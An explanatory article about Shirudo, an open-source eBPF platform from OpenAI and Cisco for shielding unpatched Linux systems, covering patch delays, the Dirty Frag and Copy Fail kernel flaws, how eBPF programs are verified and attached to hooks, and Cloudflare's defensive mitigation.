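# Shirudo, the OpenAI and Cisco shield for unpatched Linux systems

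## What is Shirudo?

Shirudo is an open-source security platform for Linux that OpenAI and Cisco released on 23 November 2026. It lets administrators load small signed programs into a running machine. Each program can stop attackers from exploiting a particular known flaw until a patch is installed. OpenAI and Cisco expect AI agents (language models that write code, run it and act on the results) to write many of these programs, with a person approving each one before it goes live.

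According to *Shirudo* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, the driving force behind the project is Isovalent, a division of Cisco that specialises in networking and security software for Linux. In Isovalent's launch post, *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo*, Thomas Graf and Liz Rice write that the name is Japanese for "shield". It is in fact the English word as Japanese speakers pronounce it.

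OpenAI and Cisco published Shirudo's source code on GitHub with documentation and a quickstart guide. According to Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026), the code has a BSD 2-Clause licence, which lets anyone use and change it, and runs on x86-64, ARM64 and RISC-V processors. These processors are used in ordinary servers and many small embedded devices. Kovacs's *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* (2026) calls the software "not yet production-ready". The launch posts describe one controlled test, in which a shield blocked an attack on a running copy of the search engine Elasticsearch.

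### One server, from the flaw to the patch

A shop that sells through a website might run the site on a single Linux server. The software on that server has two layers, either of which can contain mistakes. The bottom layer is the kernel, the core of Linux, which controls the memory, the disks and the network connection. The applications, here a web server and a database, run on top of it. An application has no direct access to the hardware, so it sends the kernel a request whenever it needs to open a file or send data.

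Suppose that on Monday the 2nd a researcher makes public a mistake in the kernel that causes it to write data outside the memory it should be using when it receives a certain sequence of requests. A flaw that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability. Each publicly listed vulnerability gets a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. People in the field also call the vulnerability itself "a CVE". For instance, CVE-2026-114938 is Java4Shell, the flaw in the Java software behind the Elasticsearch demonstration.

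A vulnerability does no harm until somebody writes an exploit, which is an input or program that uses it. In this example, a working exploit is circulating by the evening of the 2nd.

On Thursday the 5th, the kernel's maintainers publish a patch, which permanently corrects the faulty code. The patch doesn't protect the shop until the supplier of its version of Linux packages it and the shop's administrator tests it, installs it, and restarts the affected software. The restart is necessary because a running program is a copy held in memory, which doesn't change when a new file is installed on the disk. An application can be restarted on its own, but a new kernel normally requires rebooting the whole machine, which takes the shop offline for at least a few minutes. The owner puts off the reboot until a quiet Sunday, the 22nd.

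The patch window is the time between a flaw becoming exploitable and the patch running on a given machine. Here it lasts twenty days, which is not unusual. Zorz (2026) writes in *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo* that testing and deploying a patch takes "days or weeks", during which the vulnerable service stays exposed.

A shield protects the system during that window. Suppose the administrator has one ready on the 3rd and loads it without restarting anything. It blocks the step the exploit depends on, while ordinary orders still go through. The faulty code is still in the kernel on the 21st, but this exploit no longer works against it. Once the patch is installed on the 22nd, the administrator can remove the shield, which has covered nineteen of the twenty days.

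A cruder stopgap is to switch off whatever part of Linux the attack passes through. Zorz explains that an attack and a normal request may use the same operation, so blocking it outright can take the service down. With Shirudo, a team can first test whether a shield stops the attack and lets legitimate traffic through.

Shirudo relies on eBPF, often called simply BPF, a Linux facility for loading small programs into the running kernel. These programs run at set points without changing the kernel's own code. Before one can run, the kernel's verifier checks that it stays within certain limits (Alden, 2025). According to Linuxiac, Shirudo can also modify an application's bytecode, the compiled form in which Java programs run, to address flaws that eBPF cannot practically reach.

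### Shields and upatches

The "shield" in OpenAI's launch post appears to be the same thing as the "upatch" in the developers' own documents. Linuxiac expands "upatch" to "micropatch", with the u standing in for the Greek letter µ.

*shirudo*, the slides for a conference talk by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, defines an upatch as "a signed set of related BPF programs, maps, and metadata". (Maps are the tables in which eBPF programs keep their data.) The slides give network monitoring and a "shield" against a CVE as examples of what an upatch might provide. A shield, then, is the small program that blocks the specific behaviour an exploit depends on, and an upatch is the signed package that contains it. Other upatches carry programs that only monitor, and upatches for Java contain no eBPF.

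The name "Upatch" is slightly misleading, because a shield usually leaves the faulty code unchanged. However, Isovalent says a Shirudo mitigation can replace vulnerable code with fixed code, as well as block the path that a vulnerability needs or add the visibility to detect an attack. The intended uses also go beyond known vulnerabilities. Linuxiac mentions general hardening and the sandboxing of containers and AI agents, which limits the damage they can do.

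Two more terms, "operator" and "target", come from the project's documents. *Shirudo* (Bisi, 2026), a practitioner's early look at the platform, describes how the work is split between them. The operator prepares, signs and publishes the upatches, and the target is the machine that fetches, checks and loads them. In the shop, the administrator would be the operator and the web server the target. At a large company, a security team might be the operator for many thousands of targets.

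### From a kernel meeting to a public launch

OpenAI and Cisco launched Shirudo about half a year after the idea became public. Shirudo is a rewrite of Tetragon for use by AI agents. Isovalent released Tetragon, an eBPF security tool, as open source in 2022.

The idea first came up in public at the Linux Storage, Filesystem, Memory Management and BPF Summit (LSF/MM/BPF). Bootlin's *eBPF at LSFMMBPF 2026* (2026), a participant's account, places the meeting in Zagreb from 4 to 6 May 2026. The summit is an invitation-only gathering of the kernel's core developers and maintainers, closer to a workshop than a conference, and people go largely to get feedback on things they propose to build.

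John Fastabend of Isovalent spoke there about using BPF to prevent exploits. Cisco had a practical motive for the work. According to LWN's report, *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF*, the company has unusual difficulty getting security patches onto its many devices, which run custom kernels. LWN judged that the technique could substantially cut the time it takes to respond to a kernel vulnerability, but that it would not be fully effective unless developers added more hooks, which are points where the kernel calls an added program.

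Another session at the same meeting dealt with a weakness in Tetragon. Tetragon's eBPF programs pass what they observe to an ordinary process on the machine, which forwards it to a central monitoring service. LWN's *Sending packets directly from BPF* explains that an attacker who kills this process cuts off the reports. The speakers described their work on doing without it. Shirudo has no permanently running process of this kind, so its developers call it "agentless". Although the project is much concerned with AI agents, "agent" here has its older meaning of a helper program that sits on a machine and reports back.

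By the autumn the idea had a name and working code. Fastabend presented it with Daniel Borkmann and Michi Mutsuzaki at the Linux Plumbers Conference, another meeting for people who work on the kernel and closely related software, held in Prague from 5 to 7 October 2026. The conference's *eBPF Track* page (2026) lists the track as starting at 10:00 on 5 October, but the talk's entry shows no time slot. In their slides, Fastabend and colleagues trace the idea to the May meeting and report first experimental results.

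The abstract of *shirudo* (Borkmann and Fastabend, 2026) gives a broader motive than Cisco's own devices. Data-centre fleets, machines in Kubernetes clusters and devices cut off from the internet tend to have long patching and reboot cycles, and the two developers argue that AI has made such cycles too slow. The abstract begins "In times of Fable/Mythos", referring to models made by Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. It does not mention OpenAI, and both speakers are listed under Isovalent.

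The title of the talk also describes Shirudo as "live-patching" infrastructure. Kernel developers normally use that term only for replacing faulty kernel functions with corrected ones while the kernel runs, which most shields do not do.

The shortage of hooks was still a problem in October. On the *eBPF Track* page, the abstract for a talk by Anton Protopopov, also of Isovalent, describes BPF as "far from being a golden bullet" for blocking vulnerable code. The public launch was on 23 November, seven weeks after the conference opened.

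### A missing patch and an undeployed one

Shirudo does not replace patching, because the faulty code stays on the machine. An attack can still succeed if somebody removes the shield or finds a route to the flaw that the shield's author did not foresee. Shirudo's makers do not present it as a replacement either. Bisi writes that it is no "magic shield that makes vulnerable systems safe forever". LeMagIT calls the shields *rustines*, the French word for the rubber patches that cyclists glue over a puncture, to be used until real fixes arrive.

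The coverage is less clear about what the shield is waiting for, and tends to conflate two situations. A patch is missing if nobody has written it yet, and undeployed if the maintainers have published it but the machine is not yet running it. In the shop's case, the patch was missing for three days and undeployed for seventeen.

Kovacs writes that shields block exploits "while patches are prepared", which suggests that no patch exists yet. The launch material supports both that reading and another, in which a patch exists but has not been installed everywhere. OpenAI promises protection "without needing to wait for the patch or restarts" under the headline of its post, but describes teams protecting systems "while they roll out patches" in the first sentence. In its press release, Cisco (2026) offers protection "before a permanent patch is in place" in one bullet point and "while teams roll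 out a patch" in the next. "In place" could mean that the patch has been added to the source code or that it has been installed on the machine. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, covered both situations in a statement quoted by Zorz, in which he described systems that teams must keep running "while they build and roll out a fix".

What Shirudo can do depends partly on whether a patch is undeployed or missing, because this changes the information available for writing a shield. If a patch exists but hasn't been deployed, the person or AI agent writing the shield can read it. The patch shows where the mistake was and often which check the maintainers added, and a shield can sometimes apply much the same check from outside. Attackers can read the patch too, so the days after its release are risky. If no patch exists, the shield writer has to work out what to block from the faulty code or a captured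 exploit, and has no official correction to compare the result with.

The owner's options also depend on whether a patch exists. If one exists but hasn't been deployed, the owner can end the exposure any day by accepting the interruption and restarting, and the shield lets them wait for a more convenient day. If no patch exists, an owner without a shield or some other workaround can only switch off the affected service or accept the risk until the maintainers release one.

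The distinction between the two is not always clear. Bisi lists third-party appliances, closed devices whose software only the manufacturer can update, among the things that slow patching. A fix may have been in the public Linux source for a month, but the owner of such a device doesn't have it until the manufacturer ships it. Someone writing a shield is better off because they can already read the fix in the source.

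Shirudo's developers seem to have designed it mainly for flaws whose patches exist but haven't been deployed, at least in the kernel. Fastabend and colleagues describe their pipeline as one for the "window between deploy-cycles", the time between scheduled rounds of updates. Its AI agents start by reading sources such as "lore", the archive of the kernel developers' mailing lists, and "git", the code's version history, where kernel fixes appear. An operator could still write a shield for a flaw that nobody has fixed, but would start with less information.

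## Why do Linux systems stay unpatched for days or weeks?

Real kernel fixes go through the same six stages as the one in the shop example. A researcher reports the flaw, and the maintainers correct it in the main kernel. Distributions, which are ready-to-install versions of Linux such as Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, then adopt the correction. The last three stages are testing, waiting for a maintenance window (a time set aside for work that interrupts the service) and restarting.

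### From the report to the main kernel

Fixing the code can be the quick part of patching. Researchers reported Copy Fail, a kernel flaw, on 23 March 2026, and it became public in April. According to InfoQ (2026), developers had proposed and reviewed patches by 25 March, and the fix reached the main kernel on 1 April, nine days after the report.

The strain at this stage comes from the number of reports. A participant on the kernel's security mailing list says in LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports* that the list used to receive two or three a week. The rate then rose to about ten a week, with the whole increase made up of "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports, and in 2026 it reached five to ten a day. Most of these are correct, and the security team has had to bring in more maintainers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases,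 noticed the same change in the spring. Quoted in Willison (2026), he dates the change to a single month, after which the AI-made reports were "good, and they're real".

Once a fix exists, the people involved may keep quiet about it for a while. A researcher can warn the distributions through a private mailing list, whose members agree to say nothing until a set date. This silence, called an embargo, gives the distributions time to prepare their packages. Openwall, which runs the list, recorded 44 embargoed reports between January and July 2025, for all kinds of open-source software. The median embargo lasted seven days. The four for the Linux kernel lasted between nine and twenty days.

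An embargo on a kernel flaw covers the description of the flaw, but the corrected code may already be in the kernel's public source. Openwall tolerates this because it often isn't obvious that a correction is related to security. That is a reasonable risk only if few people are studying each change for signs of a flaw.

### From the main kernel to the running machine

Most distributions maintain an older kernel for years instead of shipping the newest one, and copy individual fixes into it, which is called backporting. The same fix may need adapting for several kernels. AlmaLinux, a free distribution compatible with Red Hat's, supports three releases with three different kernels, the oldest numbered 4.18. Ubuntu has even more to maintain, with a single security notice, Zaiden (2026), in *[USN-8373-1] Linux kernel vulnerabilities*, covering 24 kernel packages for various clouds and devices.

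A distribution that copies fixes selectively also has to know which ones matter. The fix for Copy Fail was in the main kernel for four weeks before the flaw became public, and the major distributions began shipping it only in the days afterward. Picking out the urgent changes is getting harder as their number grows. In July 2026, the mailing-list thread *432 Linux kernel CVEs* discussed a batch of that size. Jan Schaumann, quoted by Alsawaf (2026) in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, concluded that it is "not feasible to attempt to prioritize individual kernel changes". Shirudo's developers, Fastabend and colleagues, go further in their Plumbers slides and call the distributions' habit of deviating from the stable kernel "broken".

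The distribution tests a patch and then the customer tests it again, because a patch can cause new problems. In *Zack's Kernel News*, Brown reports a complaint by Artem Tashkinov that the kernel developers had released versions 7.0.4, 7.0.5 and 7.0.7 within days of each other, partly because earlier fixes were incomplete or had broken something else. An administrator who installed the first of these at once would soon have had to update again. A new kernel can also require new copies of third-party modules, which are add-ons such as drivers from a hardware maker. Ubuntu's upgrade normally handles this, but the administrator still has to check that the drivers work.

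The customer's own procedures then add more delay. Bisi lists dependency checks, change management and old workloads among the sources, but doesn't say how long each takes. An average would not mean much, because the time a company needs depends largely on how much an interruption would cost it.

Ubuntu's automatic updater installs security fixes within 24 hours of their release (Stanescu, 2026, *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*), but a kernel fix still needs a reboot. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers for other companies' websites, updates and reboots them on a four-week cycle, according to a company post that Fastabend and colleagues quote. If the reboots are spread evenly over the cycle, a server will wait two weeks on average for a routine fix, and nearly four if it rebooted just before the fix arrived. Live patching can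 avoid some of these reboots.

### Dirty Frag

In May 2026, two kernel flaws known as Dirty Frag became public before Linux distributions had their patches ready. Hyunwoo Kim discovered the flaws, which let an ordinary user alter the kernel's in-memory copies of protected files and so take full control of the machine. One flaw was in the code for IPsec, which many companies use for encrypted connections between offices. The other was in RxRPC, which supports a network file system called AFS.

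Kim's timeline, quoted in the Hacker News discussion *Dirtyfrag*, starts on 29 April, when Kim sent the kernel's security team details of the RxRPC flaw with a working exploit and posted a proposed patch on a public developers' list. The patch for the IPsec flaw followed on 5 May, also in public. On 7 May Kim notified the distributions under a five-day embargo, with the condition that Kim would publish too if a third party published an exploit in the meantime. A Linux.org forum thread, *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, also quotes this condition.

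The embargo ended the same day. The Record quotes Kim as saying that "an unrelated third party independently published the exploit". Kim then released the full account and a working exploit at the maintainers' request.

At least one of the exploits then in circulation was based on the public correction of 5 May, although many people assumed a leak from the private list. Its author, who goes by the name SiCk, explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026) that another security researcher had publicly likened the correction to Copy Fail. SiCk read the correction, saw what it was for and wrote an exploit, without access to Kim's work or knowledge of the embargo. The exploit was online two days after the correction. It is uncertain whether this was the one Kim had seen, since The Record describes the third party as unknown. Sam James (2026), of the Gentoo distribution, replied to SiCk that the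 episode "tells us a lot about how folks are quickly going from fixes -> exploits". SiCk called the method "standard practice" and did not mention AI.

Kim wrote in the announcement that "no patch or CVE exists", which again confuses missing patches with undeployed ones. Patches for both flaws were already public, but no distribution had one ready for its users. The next morning, Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote in *Re: Dirty Frag* that the latest stable kernels fixed the first flaw but no released version yet fixed the second.

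The distributions then took very different amounts of time to do the same work. AlmaLinux normally waits for Red Hat, but this time its technical committee decided to go ahead alone, according to AlmaLinux's *Dirty Frag* announcement (2026). Its developers backported the IPsec fix to every supported release, asked volunteers to test it, and released it for general use at 15:22 UTC on 8 May, about a day after the disclosure. Red Hat promised to speed up its fixes in *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), and the one for version 9 came out on 12 May, according to Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051201* (2026). Rocky Linux, another free distribution compatible with Red Hat's, followed on 14 May with *RLSA 2026:16206* (2026). Ubuntu's notice for its widely used 6.8 kernel came on 2 June, and a second notice that day, *USN-8371-1* (2026), covered newer kernels.

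| Distribution | Patched kernel available | Days after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AlmaLinux 8, 9 and 10 | 8 May 2026 | 1 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 | 12 May 2026 | 5 |
| Rocky Linux 9 | 14 May 2026 | 7 |
| Ubuntu 24.04, 6.8 kernel | 2 June 2026 | 26 |

These dates mark only the end of the distributions' part. Every one of the updates still needed a reboot.

On the day of the disclosure, Ubuntu published instructions for switching off the affected modules as a stopgap. AlmaLinux judged this safe for most systems, which don't use IPsec in the relevant way or AFS at all. A shield would have added little on those systems, but switching off the modules on a server that handles a company's encrypted connections would have cut those connections off. Red Hat offered an alternative that kept IPsec working, but warned that it might break some containers and the protective sandboxes in web browsers.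 A narrower block would have been most useful on machines where these workarounds would have disrupted something in use.

Patching quickly also had a drawback. On 13 May another flaw in the same code, Fragnesia, became public. In a message quoted in *Re: Linux kernel LPE* (Schaumann, 2026), Kim wrote that the 5 May correction had "accidentally activated" it. On Kim's account, the people who patched fastest fixed one flaw but exposed their systems to another. In its notice on Fragnesia, AlmaLinux (2026) asked users to upgrade and reboot again. Ubuntu's 2 June update fixed both flaws along with others, covering 21 CVE numbers in all. Ubuntu users could therefore restart once instead of twice, but they had waited more than three weeks for the update while a public exploit was in circulation.

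### More flaws, but few that attackers use

The argument that AI has made patching too slow rests partly on the number of new vulnerabilities. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports more than 100,000 across all software by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

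Flaws are also being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, or about one fixed in every twenty-three, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Maintainers may have had little time to deal with some of the rest, but for now those flaws have no patches, so better updating by companies would not help.

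The kernel's figures have grown too. Fastabend and colleagues open their slides with a jump from about 50 per week to about 33 per day, citing Kroah-Hartman's talk at the Kernel Recipes conference in September 2026. They don't state the unit, but it is most likely CVEs fixed. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) includes an account of another slide from that talk, which showed a rise from around 500 CVEs per kernel release to nearly 2,000. TechSpot (2026) gives the same figures. A release comes out every nine or ten weeks, so 500 per release is a little over 50 a week, and 2,000 is about 30 a day.

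The account on Slashdot describes most of these CVEs as low priority and often in old or obscure drivers, which most machines never load. In an interview for *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Kroah-Hartman called the recent flaws "very minor", because few systems now have users their owners don't trust, and saw no real increase in bug fixes. The argument about untrusted users applies to Dirty Frag, which an attacker can use only from inside the machine, but it is weakened because someone who breaks into a web application also gets that access.

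Clubic reports that the share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, even as the total doubled. This is good evidence that attackers don't quickly exploit every new flaw. But the amount of work may still grow, because the number of exploited flaws rises with the total. On these figures, it would go from roughly 700 or fewer in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has likewise found more attacks but little new about them. CyberScoop (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the agency found "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but good security practice, which ordinarily includes installing updates promptly, would have prevented nearly all of them. The finding therefore supports patching as a defence,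 but it doesn't show how many organisations patch in time.

### Is patching too slow?

A monthly reboot is soon enough for the great majority of flaws, because nobody attacks them. It can be soon enough for a serious flaw too, if the fix is released well before the details are published, as intended. This happened with DirtyClone, a relative of Dirty Frag. Ubuntu began releasing its fixes on 2 June, and the security firm JFrog published its research on 25 June, according to *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available* (Stanescu, 2026). An administrator who installed the fix and restarted during those 23 days was patched before the research came out.

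The claim is much stronger for the few flaws that attackers take up. Kroah-Hartman's slides for another talk, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, show the mean time to exploit falling from 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2024 and to minus 7 in 2026, which presumably means that exploitation began a week before the patch. The slide gives no source, and averages of this kind normally leave out flaws that nobody ever exploited, so these figures probably don't cover the other 98.6%. In the same slides, Kroah-Hartman advises the audience to "Ignore the doom marketing". Nobody can write a shield aimed at a flaw that no defender knows about, so the minus 7 figure is not a simple argument for shields.

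Fastabend and colleagues want critical flaws mitigated in well under 24 hours. AlmaLinux, the fastest of the four distributions in the table, took about a day to get a tested kernel to its users, who then had to reboot. Conventional kernel updates are therefore unlikely to meet the developers' standard, even when everyone hurries.

Their case is weaker for the longer delays. The four distributions started from the same public correction, and one finished 25 days before another. Much of that gap came from how each organised its work, so a slow distribution could reduce some of it without new technology. The wait for a restart is harder to shorten, because restarting interrupts the machine owner's work however quickly the patch arrives.

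## How can a small program block an attack on a running system?

A shield needs no restart because eBPF adds code to a running kernel. Isovalent compares today's problem with the one that led to eBPF more than a decade ago, when anyone who needed a kernel change had to wait for the developers to release it and for a distribution to package it. The first version of eBPF came with Linux 3.18 in December 2014, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024).

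One mistake in code added to a kernel can crash the whole machine, so every eBPF program has to pass the verifier before it runs.

### From source code to a running program

A developer usually writes an eBPF program in C. A compiler turns the C into bytecode, a list of simple instructions for an imaginary processor with eleven registers (slots that each hold one value). An ordinary program called a loader then passes the bytecode to the kernel. Shirudo also requires a valid signature at this point.

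The same shield may have to run on several kernel versions, which can store the same information at different positions in memory. As Gbadamosi and colleagues explain, the compiled program can refer to the information by name. When the program is loaded, the loader or the kernel looks up the right position for that machine.

Next, the verifier works through the paths the program could take and tracks what each register could contain, rather than trying the program out on sample inputs. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* gives the example of a program that tests whether a number is greater than 8. The verifier then records that the number is at least 9 on one branch and at most 8 on the other.

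The verifier uses this knowledge to check every memory access. A program that reads the thirteenth and fourteenth bytes of a network packet must first confirm that the packet is at least fourteen bytes long. Otherwise the verifier rejects the program, even if no shorter packet would ever arrive.

The program also has to finish, because the kernel waits for it. The verifier rejects any program that it cannot show will end, and it stops after examining one million instructions, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. Before version 5.3, the kernel accepted no loops. It now accepts a loop if the verifier can show that it ends, but the verifier normally goes through every round. According to eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, a loop of 100 rounds with about 20 instructions and a few branches uses a few thousand of the million. Nested loops can reach the limit quickly, as Zingerman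 (2026) notes in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, although newer kernels offer loop functions that avoid the problem. A simple shield, which makes a few comparisons and returns an answer, stays far below the limit.

Some safe programs still fail these checks because the verifier can't prove they are safe. According to the Q&A, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it.

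A bad shield can still pass the verifier. For example, a program that refused every request to open a file could satisfy all the rules and make the machine unusable. eBPF itself also has flaws. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, found that most of the known flaws they studied were in the code that supports programs while they run, with fewer in the verifier.

Once the verifier accepts a program, the kernel translates its bytecode into the processor's own instructions, so the program runs at close to the speed of ordinary kernel code. The program does nothing until the loader attaches it to a hook. From then on, the kernel calls it each time execution reaches that hook.

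The attachment lasts only as long as something holds a reference to it. By default, only the loader does, so the shield would disappear when the loader exits. The loader can prevent this by "pinning" the attachment in a special file system that the kernel keeps in memory. Shirudo has no permanently running process, so it relies on pinning.

An administrator removes a shield by deleting the attachment. The kernel then stops calling the program, frees its memory, and has no altered code to restore. Rebooting also removes the shield, so the machine has to load it again at startup if the new kernel still lacks the patch.

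### Hooks that observe and hooks that refuse

The choice of hook determines whether a program can block anything. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes three kinds that are useful for security. Tracepoints are fixed places where the kernel reports that something has happened. Kprobes are more flexible, since a developer can put one on almost any kernel function, including the one with the flaw. In both cases the eBPF program can read data and raise an alarm, but the kernel normally carries on whatever the program finds. (There is a small exception for kprobes: on functions that kernel developers have marked for fault testing, a program can force an error.)

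The third kind of hook belongs to the Linux Security Modules framework, or LSM. The kernel calls these hooks before it carries out a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or starting a program. An eBPF program attached to one returns zero to allow the operation or an error code to refuse it. This arrangement, called BPF LSM, has existed since Linux 5.7. The example in the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) refuses certain attempts by a program to change the permissions on its own working memory. Several eBPF programs can share a hook, and each receives the previous one's return value.

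Another method, fmod_ret (short for "modify return"), can stop a whole function from running. In *Introduce BPF_MODIFY_RET tracing progs*, Singh (2020) explains that the eBPF program runs just before the kernel function it is attached to. If the program returns anything other than zero, the kernel skips the function and gives that value to the code that called it, as though the function had run and failed.

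Shields are much harder to write because fmod_ret doesn't work on every function. Skipping a function can do harm, because the code that called it may depend on it to release a lock or fill in some memory. Singh's version therefore allowed fmod_ret only on the security hooks and on functions that developers had marked as safe to fail in tests. Tissoires later changed the second condition, in *bpf: do not rely on ALLOW_ERROR_INJECTION for fmod_ret*, to let the developers of each part of the kernel mark the functions they were willing to have modified.

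A detector, which identifies attempts to trigger a flaw, therefore needs only a kprobe on the faulty function. A mitigation, which stops those attempts, needs a hook that can block an operation and that the attack reaches before it does damage. The nearest suitable hook may be several steps before the faulty function, at a point that harmless programs also reach.

### Copy Fail

Copy Fail, the kernel flaw from the spring of 2026, shows how this works. The kernel contains encryption code for jobs such as protecting network connections. Ordinary programs can also use this code, through a type of socket called AF_ALG. A socket is usually one end of a network connection, but an AF_ALG socket connects a program to that code. The program creates the socket, "binds" it by naming the cipher it wants, and then sends data through it.

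In 2017 a developer tried to make one module in this code, algif_aead, more efficient by letting it write its output over its input instead of into separate memory. Schaumann (2026) quotes the finders' account, which traces the flaw to that change, in *CVE-2026-31431*, a message sent to a public security mailing list on 29 April. According to a reply by James, the change went into Linux 4.14, so the flaw was more than eight years old when it became public.

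With one cipher, the kernel wrote a few bytes past the end of its output area. An attacker could direct those bytes into the kernel's in-memory copy of a file they were allowed to read but not change. If the file was a program that runs with administrator rights, an ordinary user could alter it and take over the machine, much as with Dirty Frag. OSV's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026) reproduces a US government entry that listed the flaw as exploited on 1 May, two days after disclosure, and gave federal agencies until 15 May to deal with it.

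The patch mostly undoes the 2017 change, so that the module again writes its output to separate memory. An eBPF program can't make that correction. But the attacker has to bind an AF_ALG socket before reaching the faulty code, and Cloudflare's engineers blocked the attack at that step, using the LSM hook socket_bind. The pseudocode below follows *How Cloudflare responded to the "Copy Fail" Linux vulnerability*, by Arges, Zaman and Islam, except for the first test, which I added from the kernel documentation's example.

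```
at hook socket_bind:             # the kernel is about to bind a socket
    if an earlier program refused:
        refuse                   # keep that decision
    if the socket is not AF_ALG:
        allow                    # ordinary network traffic
    if the calling program is on the approved list:
        allow                    # it needs the kernel's encryption
    refuse                       # the caller gets a "not permitted" error
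```

These lines block the route to the faulty write rather than the write itself. They would also block access to any other flaw that an attacker could reach only by binding an AF_ALG socket. The shield depends on the approved list being right, and an attacker who took control of an approved program could still reach the faulty code.

The shield also stops harmless programs that bind AF_ALG sockets and aren't on the list. On an ordinary Linux machine, these can include iwd, which manages Wi-Fi connections, and cryptsetup, which sets up encrypted disks and uses the kernel's ciphers for some of its work. Most web servers and browsers are unaffected because they use their own encryption libraries. Encrypted network connections handled by the kernel also keep working, since the kernel doesn't use AF_ALG sockets to reach its own code.

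A program names its cipher when it binds the socket, so a narrower shield could in principle refuse only the affected cipher. In their slides, Fastabend and colleagues suggest blocking one step earlier, when a program creates the socket. They point out that the flaw itself is "much deeper in the stack", and that blocking a flaw rather than just detecting it often means accepting wider side effects.

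A shield at socket_bind also doesn't check sockets that programs bound before it was loaded, and it can't repair a file that an attacker has already altered in memory. To check for earlier attacks, Cloudflare's security team separately searched the logs from the 48 hours before disclosure and examined system programs for tampering. They found nothing wrong.

### How Cloudflare used the technique before Shirudo

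Cloudflare was using BPF LSM to block attacks well before Copy Fail. One Cloudflare post, written before the technique worked on ARM64 processors, gives the complete code for a program that restricts user namespaces. These let an ordinary user act as administrator inside an isolated area, and attackers have used them to gain real administrator rights. Kernel developers had resisted patches to restrict the feature, so Cloudflare used eBPF instead.

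The kernel also calls the most suitable hook for other reasons, so the program had to check which request had led to each call and let the unrelated ones through. In a single comparison by Cloudflare, this extra work increased the processor cycles needed for one permitted request from 63,294 to 70,138, or by about a tenth. Blocked users saw the misleading message "Cannot allocate memory", which could lead an administrator to look for the wrong problem.

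When Copy Fail became public, most of Cloudflare's servers ran version 6.12 of the Linux kernel, and nobody had yet backported the fix to that version. Arges and colleagues give a timeline of the company's response.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 April, 16:00 UTC | Researchers disclose Copy Fail |
| 29 April, about 21:00 UTC | Cloudflare's teams begin assessing the risk |
| 29 April, evening | Engineers try a first mitigation in a test data centre, then withdraw it |
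| Overnight | Engineers draft the BPF LSM program |
| 30 April, morning | Engineers test the program and prepare it for live use |
| 30 April, afternoon | A monitoring program records which software uses AF_ALG |
| 30 April, evening | The BPF LSM program goes out to the fleet |
| 4 May | Routine restarts resume with a patched kernel |

The people who found the flaw recommended the simplest remedy, which was to remove the faulty module. Cloudflare couldn't do this because some of its software needed the kernel's encryption. The company found the conflict in a test data centre, so it didn't disrupt customers.

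Engineers believed that only one internal service used AF_ALG, but they checked before blocking everything else. They used another eBPF program to record which software was creating these sockets, without blocking any. Within hours, it had collected data from hundreds of thousands of servers, which confirmed their belief. They then turned on the shield and confirmed that the exploit no longer worked on a test machine that had been vulnerable.

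Fastabend and colleagues, citing Cloudflare, say the mitigation took 26 to 30 hours to cover the fleet. That matches the timeline if "evening" means 18:00 to 22:00 UTC. But the timeline lists the evening of 29 April after an event at 23:01 UTC, so "evening" may refer to American time. In that case, the mitigation would have taken some hours longer.

Writing the program took up only part of Cloudflare's response time, a night at most. Five hours passed before its teams began their assessment, and they spent most of the next day testing and finding out what the shield might break. Cloudflare also already had a tool for sending BPF LSM programs to its servers, an advantage few companies share. A faster programmer, human or AI, would have saved some hours, but the company would also have had to speed up the checks to come close to the response time that Shirudo's developers want.

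Even so, the shield was much faster than restarting. After 4 May, Cloudflare kept restarting its servers on its usual four-week cycle, except for some that had just had their turn, which it restarted by hand. At that rate, the last machines would have received the patched kernel around the start of June, a month after the shield reached them.

### What eBPF cannot do

Copy Fail was easier to block because the attack had to pass through a security hook and needed a type of socket that few other programs use. Many flaws have no such hook nearby, and there may not be a separate function for a kprobe to attach to either. The compiler often copies a short kernel function's instructions into each function that uses it, which is called inlining, and the original may then no longer exist as separate code. A developer can attach a kprobe partway through the larger function, but the right position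 can change with every build of the kernel, and the kprobe still can't refuse an operation.

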